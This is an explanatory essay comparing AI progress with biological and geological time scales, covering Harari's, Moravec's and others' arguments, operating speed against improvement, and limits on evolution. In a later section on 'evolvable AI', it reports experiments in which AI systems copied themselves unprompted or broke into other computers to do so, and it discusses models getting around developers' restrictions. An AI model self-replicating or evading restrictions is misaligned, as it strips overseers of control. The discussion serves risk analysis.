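# AI progress compared with biological and geological time: the "digital time" argument

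## What the "digital time" argument claims

The digital time argument holds that computing and artificial intelligence (AI) change over months and years, while life and the Earth change over millions of years or more, and that this difference in pace matters for what will happen next and who will hold power. The label covers a family of related arguments by different authors. The roboticist Hans Moravec was making a version of it at Stanford in the 1970s. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, author of *Sapiens* and *Nexus*, has since brought it to a very large audience.

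Harari made a version of the argument at the CogX Festival in London in September 2023, when he said that AI was like an amoeba and could become a *T. rex* within 10 or 20 years. He put the same step in organic evolution at "hundreds of thousands of years", as Taylor reported in *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat* (2023), an article for *Fortune*.

That figure is too small by a factor of several thousand. An amoeba is a single cell with a nucleus, and the oldest widely accepted fossils of such cells are about 1.6 billion years old. The first dinosaurs lived roughly 230 million years ago and *T. rex* 66 to 68 million years ago, so the step from nucleated cell to dinosaur took well over a billion years. A chart in Moravec (1978), *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, uses the dates accepted at the time and places nucleated cells about 2.5 billion years ago, which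 makes the gap even longer.

Harari had the right magnitude a few months before CogX. In an interview transcribed in the blog post *Harari on AI and the future of humanity* (2023), he said that life took 4 billion years to get from the first organisms to plants and people, and that AI's passage from amoeba to *T. rex* "won't take billions of years" but perhaps a few decades or a few years. He also put amoebas at the very start of life, which is about two billion years too early. The CogX number, 300,000 years, looks like a slip of the tongue, and it weakens his case. If AI takes 10 to 20 years, the ratio is around 100 million to one with 1.4 billion years for evolution, but only around 20,000 to one with 300,000. Harari drew much the same conclusion either way, which suggests that his argument depends little on the size of the ratio.

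The argument depends more on what the *T. rex* stands for, but in the interview Harari asks what an AI *T. rex* would look like and does not answer. A dinosaur is bigger than an amoeba and has a brain, but evolution was not moving from one to the other along a single scale, and amoebas have outlasted *T. rex* by 66 million years. His reason for the different time scale, that computers are always on while organic beings need rest, is also too weak to support the claim. A person who sleeps eight hours is awake for two thirds of the day, so a machine that never stops gains a factor of 1.5, and the comparison needs a factor in the millions.

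### Four time scales and a doubling time

Geological time is the longest of the scales involved. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, a span usually called deep time, and geologists divide its history into epochs and periods that mostly last millions or tens of millions of years. Some events in that history happened much faster. The asteroid that struck at the end of the age of dinosaurs arrived in seconds, and geologists use the layer of debris it left as a boundary.

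Evolutionary time is the time over which species and body plans change, typically hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions of years. For example, a great diversity of large multicellular animals appeared more than 500 million years ago. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI’s Future* and most textbooks call this the Cambrian explosion. Life had existed for about three billion years by then.

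Cultural time runs from decades to thousands of years. Farming is about 12,000 years old, and printing with movable type in Europe is less than 600 years old. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, an essay from the forum LessWrong, estimates that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. The estimate compares how quickly each accumulates information. Evolution gets one update per generation, while a brain takes on the order of a billion learning steps in a lifetime. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn is passed on through culture, that leaves the equivalent of 100,000 steps. The one part in 10,000 is an assumption, so the estimate could easily be off by a factor of ten or more. The essay does not support the digital time argument, because it considers the evolution of human abilities a very bad guide to what will happen when people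 train AI systems, given how differently the two processes work.

Computational time is the time it takes for one generation of machines or programs to give way to a better one, which is months to years. A growth rate is the natural measure because many quantities in computing have grown exponentially, multiplying by the same factor in each equal period. In the Long Now Foundation talk *What is Intelligence?* (2025), Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, said that AI models grew in size by a factor of about 1.25 a year from 1950 on. He said the factor rose to 3.72 after researchers found that making predictive models bigger made them better.

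A yearly growth factor is easier to picture as a doubling time. If a model grows from size N₀ to N₀ × e^(rt) in t years, its continuous growth rate r is the natural logarithm of the yearly factor, and its doubling time is ln 2 / r. For a factor of 1.25, r is 0.223 and the doubling time is 3.1 years. For a factor of 3.72, r is 1.314 and the doubling time is a little over six months. After ten years at the old rate, a model is about nine times larger, which is nearly one order of magnitude (a factor of ten). After ten years at the new rate, it is about 500,000 times larger, which is between five and six orders of magnitude.

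A doubling time measures how fast a quantity grows, while the 1.4 billion years between amoeba and dinosaur is how long one particular transition took. Dividing the 1.4 billion years by a doubling time gives an enormous figure with no clear meaning. Comparing the speeds of two processes requires either the time each took to undergo the same amount of change or the doubling time of the same quantity in both.

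### Where different authors draw the line

Moravec wrote his essay in 1976 and revised it in 1978. It ends with the claim that evolution by DNA, random mutation and natural selection "may be completely replaced" by a much faster cultural and technological evolution directed by intelligence. Later retellings of such claims tend to drop the "may". Moravec thought that global civilisation was already developing new capabilities orders of magnitude faster than biology, although biology had "a massive head start". He also thought that the two were fundamentally the same process, since both try many possibilities, keep the best and combine successes from separate lines. On this view, the faster process includes human culture as well as computers, and intelligent machines continue something people have been doing for a long time.

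Harari once drew the line in a similar place. In a February 2017 lecture, the Carnegie Council's *Homo Deus*, he said that 4 billion years of natural selection might give way to human design within the coming century, and that people might also create the first inorganic life. He said *Homo sapiens* would probably disappear within a century or two because people would upgrade themselves, not because robots would kill them. By 2023 he had moved humans to the other side of that line. In a conversation with the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin for Big Think, he named two important events in the history of life, the appearance of organic life 4 billion years ago and the beginning of inorganic evolution now. He placed amoebas, dinosaurs and humans together in the period between them, when "it's all organic". In an October 2024 public discussion in San Francisco, the Center for Humane Technology's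 *Yuval Noah Harari*, he said that AI moves at an inorganic speed and people move much more slowly.

In *The new Geological Age that never was*, the physicist Orfeu Bertolami (2026) contrasts the fast pace of all human activity with the slow pace of the Earth. He starts from a dispute among geologists. A working group had proposed a new epoch, the Anthropocene, to cover the period in which human activity dominates the planet, with the sediments of Crawford Lake in Canada as its reference layer. The responsible geological bodies rejected the proposal in 2024. Bertolami suspects that the problem was the requirement for a single layer. In his view, people now change the planet so quickly that the period needs a series of rock or mud profiles to represent it, perhaps one rich in discarded computer hardware and another in the remains of solar panels and wind turbines. He proposes the name Transientocene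 for an age whose only dependable features are acceleration and impermanence, and suggests resetting the clock of history to "a new and ultrafast time scale".

AI is only one part of the argument, which also covers the internet, the climate crisis and political upheaval. The paper gives good reasons to think that geological units suit the present badly. Its case that the present needs its own time scale is weaker, since geologists already treat sudden events as boundaries. It is also hard to see how a time scale could be useful without a typical duration.

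Bertolami and Harari agree that something has become very fast, but disagree about whether people are part of it. The answer greatly affects any conclusion about power. If human culture is the fast thing, the danger is that people change the planet so quickly that they endanger the long-term survival of all species, including their own, as Bertolami argues. Speed threatens people in the way Harari describes only if they are slow, like amoebas.

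### The argument in five premises

Stated in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Machines improve substantially over a span of years.
2. Comparable biological change took millions of years or more.
3. The two changes are changes in the same kind of quantity.
4. The fast rate will last.
5. Whatever changes faster gains power over what changes slowly.

Premises 1 to 4 imply that within years or decades, machines will make as much progress as life made over millions of years or longer. Together with premise 5, they imply that machines, or the people who control them, will come to dominate those who cannot keep up. Someone can accept the forecast about progress but reject the conclusion about dominance.

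Few people dispute the first premise, and the second is sound as far as its dates go. But the word "comparable" in the second premise depends on premise 3, where most of the difficulty lies. Moravec's point that evolution and engineering both work by trial and selection does not settle the matter, because two processes can work the same way and still produce different things. Premise 3 needs a quantity that can be measured in both evolution and engineering.

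The growth of nervous systems can be compared with the growth of AI models. Moravec wrote that a hundred neurons are enough to control most animals that stay in one place, that a bee has about a million brain cells, and that animals with near-human intelligence have about a hundred billion neurons. His 1978 chart dates the first neuron to a billion years ago. Going from a hundred neurons to a hundred billion in that time takes about 30 doublings, or one every 33 million years. By Agüera y Arcas's recent figure, AI models double in size about every six months, which is about 60 million times faster. Current estimates date the first neuron later than Moravec's chart does, but using them would change this ratio by less than a factor of two. Moravec later used computing power to estimate a ratio closer to ten million.

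One version of the argument compares growth in the size of AI models with growth in the size of brains, which at least nominally compares like with like. Its weakness is that size may not be what matters. The adjustable numbers in an AI model correspond, if to anything in a brain, to the connections between neurons rather than the neurons themselves. Moravec's essay also reports that elephants have brains about five times the size of a human's and killer whales about seven times, yet neither has built a computer. He attributes the human lead to culture. If brain size tracks ability so loosely among animals, the ratio between model growth and brain growth describes only size, and a further argument is needed to show what either can do.

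Premise 4 is an assumption about the future, and the growth rates already quoted give some reason to treat it with care. A ten-year projection of model sizes at the old factor of 1.25, made just before the change to 3.72, would have been too low by a factor of more than 50,000. Moravec erred in the other direction. He judged that computers were about a million times too slow to match the human nervous system, that the gap could close in ten years, and that machines might equal people "perhaps by the next decade", but they did not do so in the 1980s. Harari's 10 or 20 years depends on the same kind of projection, and he does not say which rate he is projecting.

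Premise 5 is the least argued for of the five. Harari usually supports it by saying that people need time to adapt and will not have it. But much of what he says about power is a separate argument that would hold equally well if AI improved slowly, and it may well be the better one. In the 2023 interview, he argues that AI is the first technology that can make decisions by itself and create new ideas, unlike the atom bomb, which could not choose its target, or the printing press, which could not write a page. When a bank lets an AI decide on loans, he says, power has already shifted from humans to AI.

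Agüera y Arcas shows that one can accept very fast growth without premise 5. He calls the growth in model sizes "absolutely explosive", but the Long Now Foundation's director, Rebecca Lendl, introduced his talk as a case for symbiosis between people and AI, on the grounds that life on Earth does not tend to work by one species dominating another. Harari does not treat the outcome as fixed either. In San Francisco he asked companies to develop AI more slowly, which makes sense only if people can still choose the rate in premise 4.

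## Running fast and improving fast are different things

The digital time argument often treats two claims about speed as one. The first is about operating speed, or how fast a mind or machine carries out its steps. The second is about the rate of improvement, or how fast successive versions of a system become more capable. The natural comparison is with a brain for operating speed and with a line of species for improvement. Harari's remark that computers are always on while people have to rest is about operating speed, but he uses it to explain why AI will improve so quickly from amoeba to *T. rex*.

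Running fast and improving fast can each occur without the other. UNIVAC I, a computer that the US Census Bureau began using in 1951, did about 1,900 additions a second, thousands of times more than a clerk with a desk calculator. It could not reason about what the figures meant, and twelve years of running at that speed did not bring it any closer to doing so.

Anthropic's Claude Fable is slow but improving. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scores AI models on an "Intelligence Index" made up of nine tests. In the firm's *LLM Leaderboard* for late October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1's best score was 50. By November its successor, Fable 5.2, led the leaderboard with 65, although perhaps a point of the rise came from changes to the index. Fable 5.2 took 41.5 minutes per task at its top setting. The quickest model in the firm's *Comparison of Models*, GPT-6 Luna at its low setting, took 0.6 minutes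 per task and had scored 10 in October.

Operators can also change a model's speed without changing the model. Language models write in tokens, chunks of text that average about three quarters of an English word. The developers of vLLM, an open-source program for running models, report that one company used it to serve DeepSeek V3.2 at 230 tokens a second, more than four times the speed most other providers report for the same model. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic sells a faster version of Claude Opus 4.6 at six times the normal price. Willison (2025) also described a slower setup, in which a developer ran the very large model Kimi K2 Thinking on two desktop computers at 15 tokens a second, with no loss of quality.

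### A mind run a million times faster

Claims that machines could think enormously faster than people usually start from the speed of the brain's parts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the reasoning in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. The fastest observed neurons fire 1,000 times a second, and the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at 150 metres a second, half a millionth of the speed of light. A processor's clock ticks a few billion times a second. Bostrom and Yudkowsky think it should therefore be physically possible to build a brain that computes a million times as fast as a human one, without shrinking it or rewriting its software. Such a brain would do a year's thinking in about 31.5 seconds and a thousand years' thinking in just under nine hours.

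Bostrom uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a system that does what a person can do, only much faster. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of part of his book, contrasts it with a quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, however long they take. The summary also gives a higher ratio, with digital components ten million times faster than neurons. Comparing a two-gigahertz processor with a neuron that fires 200 times a second gives this figure.

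The writer Vernor Vinge called a sped-up human mind a "weak superintelligence", and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. Presumably it would not, because the speed-up gives the dog no new abilities.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky explain subjective time using an upload, a hypothetical copy of a brain running on a computer. If an upload runs a thousand times faster than the original brain, one second on the clock is 17 minutes for the upload, so it could finish the newspaper and send a few emails while watching a dropped mug fall. This differs from time only seeming to pass slowly, as it can on a stimulant, when the brain probably does its basic computing at much the same speed. The difference between clock time and subjective time could matter morally. A four-year prison sentence measured by the clock would last 4,000 subjective years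 for that upload, while one measured in subjective time would be over in a day and a half. Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose, without arguing for it, that subjective duration is what counts when the length of an experience matters.

The world would also seem larger to a faster mind. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* points out that the subjective speed of light depends on how fast one thinks. At a millionfold speed-up, light travels only 300 metres in a subjective second, and a message to the far side of the Earth and back takes at least a day and a half of subjective time.

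*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes a society of digital minds living in a virtual world. As the computers running them speed up, the only change they notice may be that the physical world slows down. From the inside, then, a pure increase in operating speed is not an improvement.

The millionfold speed-up is reasonable as a claim about what physics allows, though nobody has yet emulated a human brain at any speed. The claim also leaves out the computing power required. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* observes that an emulated mind running twice as fast needs about twice the computing power. A millionfold speed-up would therefore need about as much as a million copies at normal speed, and for many purposes the copies would be more useful.

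### Clock rate is not thinking rate

A system with faster components thinks faster by the same ratio only if both systems need the same number of sequential steps to do the same work. An emulated brain would meet that condition by design. Existing computers do not, because a brain's neurons, though slow, work in parallel, and there are about 86 billion of them.

In *Living Together*, the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence (2017) cites an estimate that simulating a brain would take over 10^18 operations a second, about the combined power of the fifty fastest supercomputers at the time. A typical desktop computer managed around 10^10. On those figures, simulating a brain would take a hundred million times the computing power of a desktop, even though the desktop's clock ran millions of times faster than the brain's neurons. The estimate is very uncertain. *The New World*, a set of university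 lecture notes, uses the same 2009 research but puts the requirement at a single 16-petaflop supercomputer (1.6 × 10^16 operations a second), about sixty times less. On either estimate, clock rate is a bad guide to how much computation a brain or computer can do.

Language models also need a great many operations for each word. According to *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, for every token. Each parameter takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so one token takes roughly 100 billion operations. A processor that ran at three billion ticks a second and did one operation per tick would need about half a minute to write one token. The model writes 78 tokens a second because its hardware does trillions of operations a second in parallel, much as a brain does.

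### How fast language models write

Timing the output is more informative. A comfortable pace for narration is about 160 words a minute, and adults read silently at around 240. The table compares those rates with output speeds that Artificial Analysis measured in late October 2026, converted at three quarters of a word per token.

| Model | Tokens per second | Words per minute | Multiple of speech | Multiple of reading |
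|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 32 | 1,440 | 9 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 79 | 3,555 | 22 | 15 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 83 | 3,735 | 23 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 97 | 4,365 | 27 | 18 |
| Celeris-1 | 1,663 | 74,835 | 468 | 312 |

The most capable models in the table write 20 to 30 times as fast as a person speaks. Celeris-1, the fastest model measured, would have to be about 2,000 times faster to have a millionfold advantage.

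Even these multiples overstate the models' speed, because they leave out the time a model spends reasoning before it answers. At its top setting, Claude Opus 5.5 began an answer of about 375 words after 644 seconds and finished it after 649. That is 35 words a minute overall, which is slower than speech. The model presumably spent most of that time generating tens of thousands of words of reasoning, and a person might need hours or days to think the same question through. The ratio of model speed to human speed therefore depends heavily on whether one counts the words in the answer, the words of reasoning or the time taken to solve the problem.

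Models have a much larger speed advantage in reading. Genewein and colleagues note that models can take in several books in seconds. A person reading 240 words a minute needs about seven hours for one book of 100,000 words, so models read thousands of times faster.

In a lecture criticising Bostrom, the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) said it was hard to relate speed itself to any advance in a program's intelligence. In his view, pattern recognition depends on efficient indexing and retrieval from memory, while adding parallel hardware can always provide more raw speed.

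That claim looks too strong for recent models, because users can choose how long the models reason. GPT-6 Astra scored 43 on the Artificial Analysis index at its low setting, where answers began after two seconds. It scored 55 at its high setting, after 38 seconds, and 57 at its maximum, after 237 seconds. A machine that ran ten times faster could do the same maximum amount of reasoning in 24 seconds, so operating speed does add some ability.

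But extra thinking time helps less and less. Claude Fable 5.1 gained only two points when it took 218 seconds to begin answering instead of nine, while the next version of Fable gained about 15. At least in this case, improving the model raised the score far more than giving the old one longer to think.

### Lawrence's comparison of bandwidth

The largest ratio in this literature compares how fast people and machines communicate. Lawrence (2026), in a table he uses in talks, puts a person at 2,000 bits a minute and a machine at 600 billion, which is 300 million times as fast. One bit is the information gained from learning the result of a fair coin toss.

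Lawrence's own interest is in how communication compares with computing power. In the 2017 paper he defines an "embodiment factor":

embodiment factor = computing power / communication bandwidth

Lawrence calculates a factor by dividing the operations a computer or person performs each second by the bits they can send each second. A desktop computer that does 10^10 operations a second and sends 10^9 bits a second has a factor of 10. For a person, he divides 10^18 operations by about 100 bits and gets 10^16. People can share almost nothing of what their brains compute, so they have to model one another and convey a lot with a few signals. In Lawrence's example, someone comes home to a grieving partner and, without a word, puts the kettle on for her favourite drink.

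The ratio of 300 million is a misleading measure of how much faster machines communicate, because it compares the information in human language with the capacity of a data link, whatever the link carries. The human rate of 2,000 bits a minute, at 160 words a minute, comes to 12.5 bits a word. At 12.5 bits a word, GPT-6 Astra puts out about 44,000 bits a minute, which is 22 times the human rate and less than a ten-millionth of the link's capacity.

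The full capacity does matter for copying. The version of Kimi K2 Thinking that ran on two desktops is a 658-gigabyte file, according to Willison. Lawrence's machine could send it in nine minutes, while a person speaking at 2,000 bits a minute would need 5,000 years.

Lawrence's ratio also supports an argument against superintelligence. According to *Machine Learning Futures 6* (2016), people's emotional intelligence may result from their limited ability to communicate. If so, a machine without that limit might never develop emotional intelligence, and an intelligence that outperforms people in every respect might be impossible. Genewein and colleagues discuss Lawrence's related argument that high-bandwidth machines may not need the coarse abstractions people use, and so may not learn to form them. They reply that training on human data seems to give models human abstractions, at least to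 some degree, but they leave open whether that is enough. The performance of current models supports their reply.

### Rao's "artificial time"

The essayist Venkatesh Rao proposes thinking about AI in terms of time instead of intelligence. He defines "artificial time" as experience that machines accumulate and people can attach to their own minds. Training a model takes powerful computers and vast amounts of data, but the finished model can often run on a personal device, so anyone can draw on the experience stored in it.

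Rao's main example is the chess player Magnus Carlsen, who grew up training with chess programs and beat Viswanathan Anand in 2013. Carlsen is 21 years younger than Anand, but Rao suggests that as a player he might be 200 years old, and that whoever unseats him will be 2,000. Rao says he made these numbers up.

A system's accumulated experience depends on how fast it runs, for how long and in how many copies, and it leads to improvement only if the system learns from it. It is therefore different from both operating speed and rate of improvement. Rao's unit of experience is also unstable. He discounts human experience for repetition, so a century in a stable town of 10,000 people, nominally a million years of life, might count as only 230 years. Machine experience needs a discount too. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that Rao cites, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days of training,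 while someone who played ten games a day for 20 years would play 73,000. The program became better than any human player, but people become very good after a small fraction of those games, so a person probably learns much more from a year of practice than a machine does from the same number of games.

Rao's idea is more useful for thinking about power. In Harari's version of the digital time argument, people are the slow party and the gains from speed go to the machines. In Rao's version, people get some of those gains, as Carlsen did, and can improve faster even though they don't think any faster.

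### Speed in *From AGI to ASI*

Genewein and colleagues give the most careful recent list of the advantages that digital systems have over brains. Several involve speed. Machines can take in and put out information at ever higher bandwidth. With more computing power, they can finish a chain of steps sooner or follow more lines of thought at once. They can also copy themselves along with their memories, and the copies can share what they have learned. All of these advantages grow as computers get better, so how fast digital systems operate depends partly on how fast hardware improves.

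The report also lists limits. Signals cannot travel faster than light, and erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy. Experiments on the weather, living organisms or economies must run in real time unless someone can simulate them precisely enough, and building things takes time however quickly the builder thinks.

Speed is only a small part of the report's description of superintelligence. Such a system would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and it would finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. That tenfold speed-up is much smaller than Yudkowsky's millionfold one, and the main difficulty in meeting the standard is being able to do the work at any speed.

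## Why software can change faster than species

A species changes as some of its members leave more offspring than others, while developers change an AI model by training it, testing it and replacing it with a better one. The two processes differ in how long a generation lasts, where new variants come from, how improvements spread and what happens to learned skills. All four differences help software change faster, but some matter far more than others.

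### Generation time

A human generation lasts 20 years or more, while the leading AI companies release new models every few months. If a new model takes three months, the digital generation is at least 80 times shorter. That is an advantage, but the digital time argument relies on comparisons that involve factors in the millions.

Short generations do not guarantee progress either. Some bacteria can divide every 20 minutes, so they could go through 350,000 generations in a little over 13 years. The human line has gone through about that many since it split from the chimpanzees, but after 13 years the bacteria would still be bacteria. Most of the difference in outcome must therefore come from how much each generation gains.

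### Random mutation and gradient descent

Mutations are random with respect to what an organism needs. In mammals, about one DNA letter in a hundred million changes each generation, according to the essay *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. That comes to some 30 errors in each copy of the human genome. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, and selection has to remove them while spreading the few that help.

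Developers train a neural network by a more direct method, called gradient descent. They choose a measure of error, such as how badly the network predicts the next word of a text. A program then calculates whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the error, and shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this step many thousands of times. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, describes gradient descent as the basis of modern machine learning.

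Gradient descent's advantage over random change grows with the size of the network. In a network with n parameters, a small random change typically alters the error only about 1/√n as much as a change of the same size along the gradient, or roughly one thirty-thousandth as much with a billion parameters. Half of all random changes also increase the error. A large population can make up some of the difference by trying many variants at once.

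Engineers choose what a model should learn, and gradient descent usually works within a design they have already chosen. They make these choices partly by reasoning and partly by trial and error. Their trial and error resembles evolution more than gradient descent does, but they can abandon a design and start again, or borrow a part from an unrelated system. Evolution cannot do this because every ancestor of a living animal had to survive long enough to breed.

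### Inheritance and copying

Animals inherit their genes from their parents, so a useful gene spreads only as fast as its carriers outbreed everyone else. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) gives an example in which one individual in 16 has a trait that raises its expected number of offspring by 2%. The trait needs about 130 generations to reach half the population, which is 2,600 years for a species with 20-year generations. An innovation built from ten such steps would take 26,000 years, even if the right variants always appeared when needed.

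A company can install a better model on all its servers within days, giving every user the improvement. If the developers publish the model's parameters, strangers can copy it too. Bacteria can similarly acquire antibiotic resistance by copying genes from quite different lineages, as Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* points out. Copying from unrelated sources therefore separates software from animals more clearly than from life in general.

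### Learned skills

When a violinist dies, the skill is lost, except for what pupils have picked up. Teaching and writing reduce such losses, which is one reason culture can change faster than genes. A trained model's skills are stored in a file, and an exact copy will work just as well in ten years.

Keeping a skill while adding new ones is harder. Erden describes experiments in which networks trained on one task and then on another lost much of their ability at the first. Networks that practised both tasks together, or saw old examples again during the new training, kept both abilities, so they had enough capacity for both. Erden concludes that current methods are completely incapable of adding new knowledge to old, and that replaying old examples becomes impractical as their number grows.

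Developers can keep a model's old file, mix old training data with new, and release models that are better at many things at once. In everyday use, though, a language model that works something out during a conversation does not normally change its parameters, so the discovery is lost afterwards unless someone saves it.

### How many bits can selection add?

Several theorists have tried to put a number on the slowness of evolution by measuring the information that selection adds. Suppose that each pair of animals has four young and two survive to breed. Selection has then removed half of the generation, which supplies one bit of information, as a coin toss does. Worden gives the general limit, for a species with b offspring per pair, as

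maximum gain ≈ log₂(b/2) bits per generation.

If each couple has four offspring, natural selection can add at most one bit of information to a species per generation. With 16 offspring, it can add at most three. A population that starts with equal numbers of blue-eyed and brown-eyed members and ends with only blue-eyed ones has gained one bit. The limit applies to all traits combined, so a bit used for the immune system is not available for the brain. The geneticist Motoo Kimura arrived at a limit of one bit per generation in 1961.

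The human and chimpanzee lines separated about 7 million years ago, or 350,000 generations at 20 years each. At a limit of one bit per generation, selection could have added at most 350,000 bits since then, or about 44 kilobytes. The human genome has room for about 6 billion bits. If the limit is right, selection can have specified very little of what is new in humans. Worden concludes that people share about 99% of their brain design with other primates and mostly have more of the same circuits.

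The physicist David MacKay showed in 1999 that a population can gain fitness much faster with sexual reproduction than with mutation alone. In his model, a genome has G positions, each either good or bad, and an animal's fitness is the number of good ones. Animals in a random starting population have G/2 good positions on average, with a spread of around √G. Removing the less fit half of the young raises the average by an amount similar to the spread. If mutation is the only source of variety, the survivors soon become too alike for this to continue, and the gain falls to about one bit per generation. Sexual recombination shuffles the parents' genes and restores the spread, so the population can keep gaining around √G bits per generation. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) gives the same square-root rule for sexual populations under this kind of selection.

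Worden uses a figure of 100 million bits for the human genome, which makes √G 10,000. A population gaining 10,000 bits per generation would have nearly every position right after something like 10,000 generations, or 200,000 years. The human line has had 35 times as long since it split from chimpanzees, so in MacKay's model the speed limit hardly restricts what selection could have done.

Worden calls the model absurd because fitness is not a sum of independent parts. Cells, for example, release energy through a cycle of reactions, each with its own enzyme, and if one enzyme fails, the others are of little use. This objection is good where evolution has to produce a new protein or organ, but much weaker for a trait like height, which depends on many genes with small effects. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) note in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* that genetic studies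 find this pattern in many traits.

Hledík and colleagues also prove a more general limit:

maximum gain = k × N × C bits per generation.

N is the size of the population, and C measures how much fitness varies within it. The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. If half the population breeds equally and the other half does not breed, C is 1. With 10,000 breeding adults, Worden's figure for early *Homo sapiens*, the limit is 20,000 bits per generation.

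This is only an upper bound, so real populations may gain far less. But the proof explains why the older limits were so strict. Selection strong enough to establish a gene in a single generation yields only one bit per unit of C, while weak selection can yield up to N bits per unit. Hledík and colleagues say that Kimura and Worden got much tighter limits because their calculations left out the role of chance in evolution.

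The limit of one bit per generation depends on particular assumptions, so *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* is wrong to present it as a law for all mammals. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* explains how random mating loosens the limit.

The bits also count different things. Worden counts information expressed in bodies and behaviour, MacKay counts good positions in a genome, and Hledík and colleagues measure how far selection moves a population from where chance would have left it. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) makes what it calls a prima facie case for another measure. Because these measures differ, dividing the size of a model file by 350,000 bits would not show how much faster AI learns.

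The information argument helps explain the difference in speed. An animal's success or failure in breeding provides one crude signal about its whole genome, while gradient descent calculates a separate correction for every parameter at every step. Language models also have a head start because they train on text that people have written. They learn in months from the results of thousands of years of culture, which depended on brains that took hundreds of millions of years to evolve.

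### Evolvable AI

Evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and AI researcher Luc Steels argued in the journal *PNAS* in April 2026 that AI could begin to evolve in the biological sense. They use "evolvable AI" to mean systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution, which requires copies that vary, pass on their variations and spread more or less widely because of those variations.

The paper distinguishes two ways AI could evolve. In a "breeder" scenario, people choose which variants to keep and control their reproduction, as farmers do with cattle. In an "ecosystem" scenario, AI systems copy themselves in an open environment, and the variants that spread best become common, whether or not anyone wants them. The abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, lists developments that push AI towards open-ended evolution, including evolutionary searches for better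 prompts and models, and agents that deploy themselves. The paper suggests that the result could be a "Life 2.0", and proposes controlling replication and applying selection pressures that discourage deception.

They also think breeding AI is riskier than breeding animals. A figure from the paper, published by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, illustrates why. Farmers have selected for traits that do not affect their control over an animal's reproduction, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may weaken their control over how AI reproduces. For example, giving more milk does not help a cow escape, but being better at programming may well help a model get around restrictions.

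### The objection that AI does not evolve

AI development can also be described as engineering, without reference to evolution. No population has to reproduce, and designers choose the goals. A company can train one model, delete it and build the next from a different design. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes a related point from the engineer Eric Drexler, that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on "whole systems facing survival pressures".

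Boudry accepts that some AI development involves variation and selection, but calls it domestication. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he argues that people set the benchmarks and control reproduction at each stage. He sees no reason to expect such a process to produce selfish machines. A gene's future depends on whether it gets copied, but deceiving users does not help a deployed model get copied.

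Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer in *Reply to Boudry* that developers do not understand AI's internal workings, so they increasingly have to judge it by its behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry responds that dog breeders worked for millennia without knowing any genetics. His example shows that people can domesticate something they do not understand, but dogs were never getting better at the skills their breeders used to control them.

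The reply also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into other computers to do so. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that this self-copying is not yet a result of evolution. But it removes one obstacle to the ecosystem scenario, because evolution cannot escape human control while people make all the copies.

The two sides agree more than they appear to in the exchange. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents because he thinks a few million generations of competition could produce something dangerous. A million human generations would take 20 million years. A program that copied itself every minute would get through a million generations in less than two years, although large models would be much slower and every copy would need a computer. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) ask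 for measurable thresholds so that regulators can tell when a system has become evolvable enough to need controls.

In Pharyngula's *Biology don’t care* (September 2026), the biologist PZ Myers complained that AI advocates in an online conversation were using the language and concepts of evolutionary biology in a "crude, mangled, ignorant way". His complaint would also fit some academic work. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) calls the years from 1956 to 1986 AI's "Paleozoic" era. The Earth's Paleozoic lasted about 290 million years, some ten million times longer, but the ratio is meaningless because the three researchers chose when AI's era began and ended.

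The comparisons of copying, retention and directed change still hold despite this criticism, because they describe what developers do, whether or not it is called evolution. It even strengthens the case for rapid improvement, since gradient descent and deliberate design are fast largely because they do not have to wait for blind selection. But it weakens the further claim that fast improvement leads to a struggle for dominance. Organisms compete to survive and reproduce because their ancestors did so successfully, and a model that people select for writing good software has no such history unless it begins to spread by its own efforts.

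## Growth in computing since the 1940s, set against the growth of brains

In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) makes the most specific claim about how much faster machines develop than brains. He compared the largest nervous systems since the Cambrian explosion with the memory of large computers since about 1940, and concluded that people were "re-evolving mind (in a fashion)" about ten million times as fast as evolution first produced it. *Power and Presence* (1998), a chapter from one of his books, gives the same figure.

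To get the figure, Moravec matched animals with computers that had about as many bits of memory as the animals had neurons.

| Animals | Neurons | Years ago | Computers with as many bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wormlike animals | a few hundred | 570 million | 1940 |
| Earliest vertebrates | 100,000 | 470 million | 1955 |
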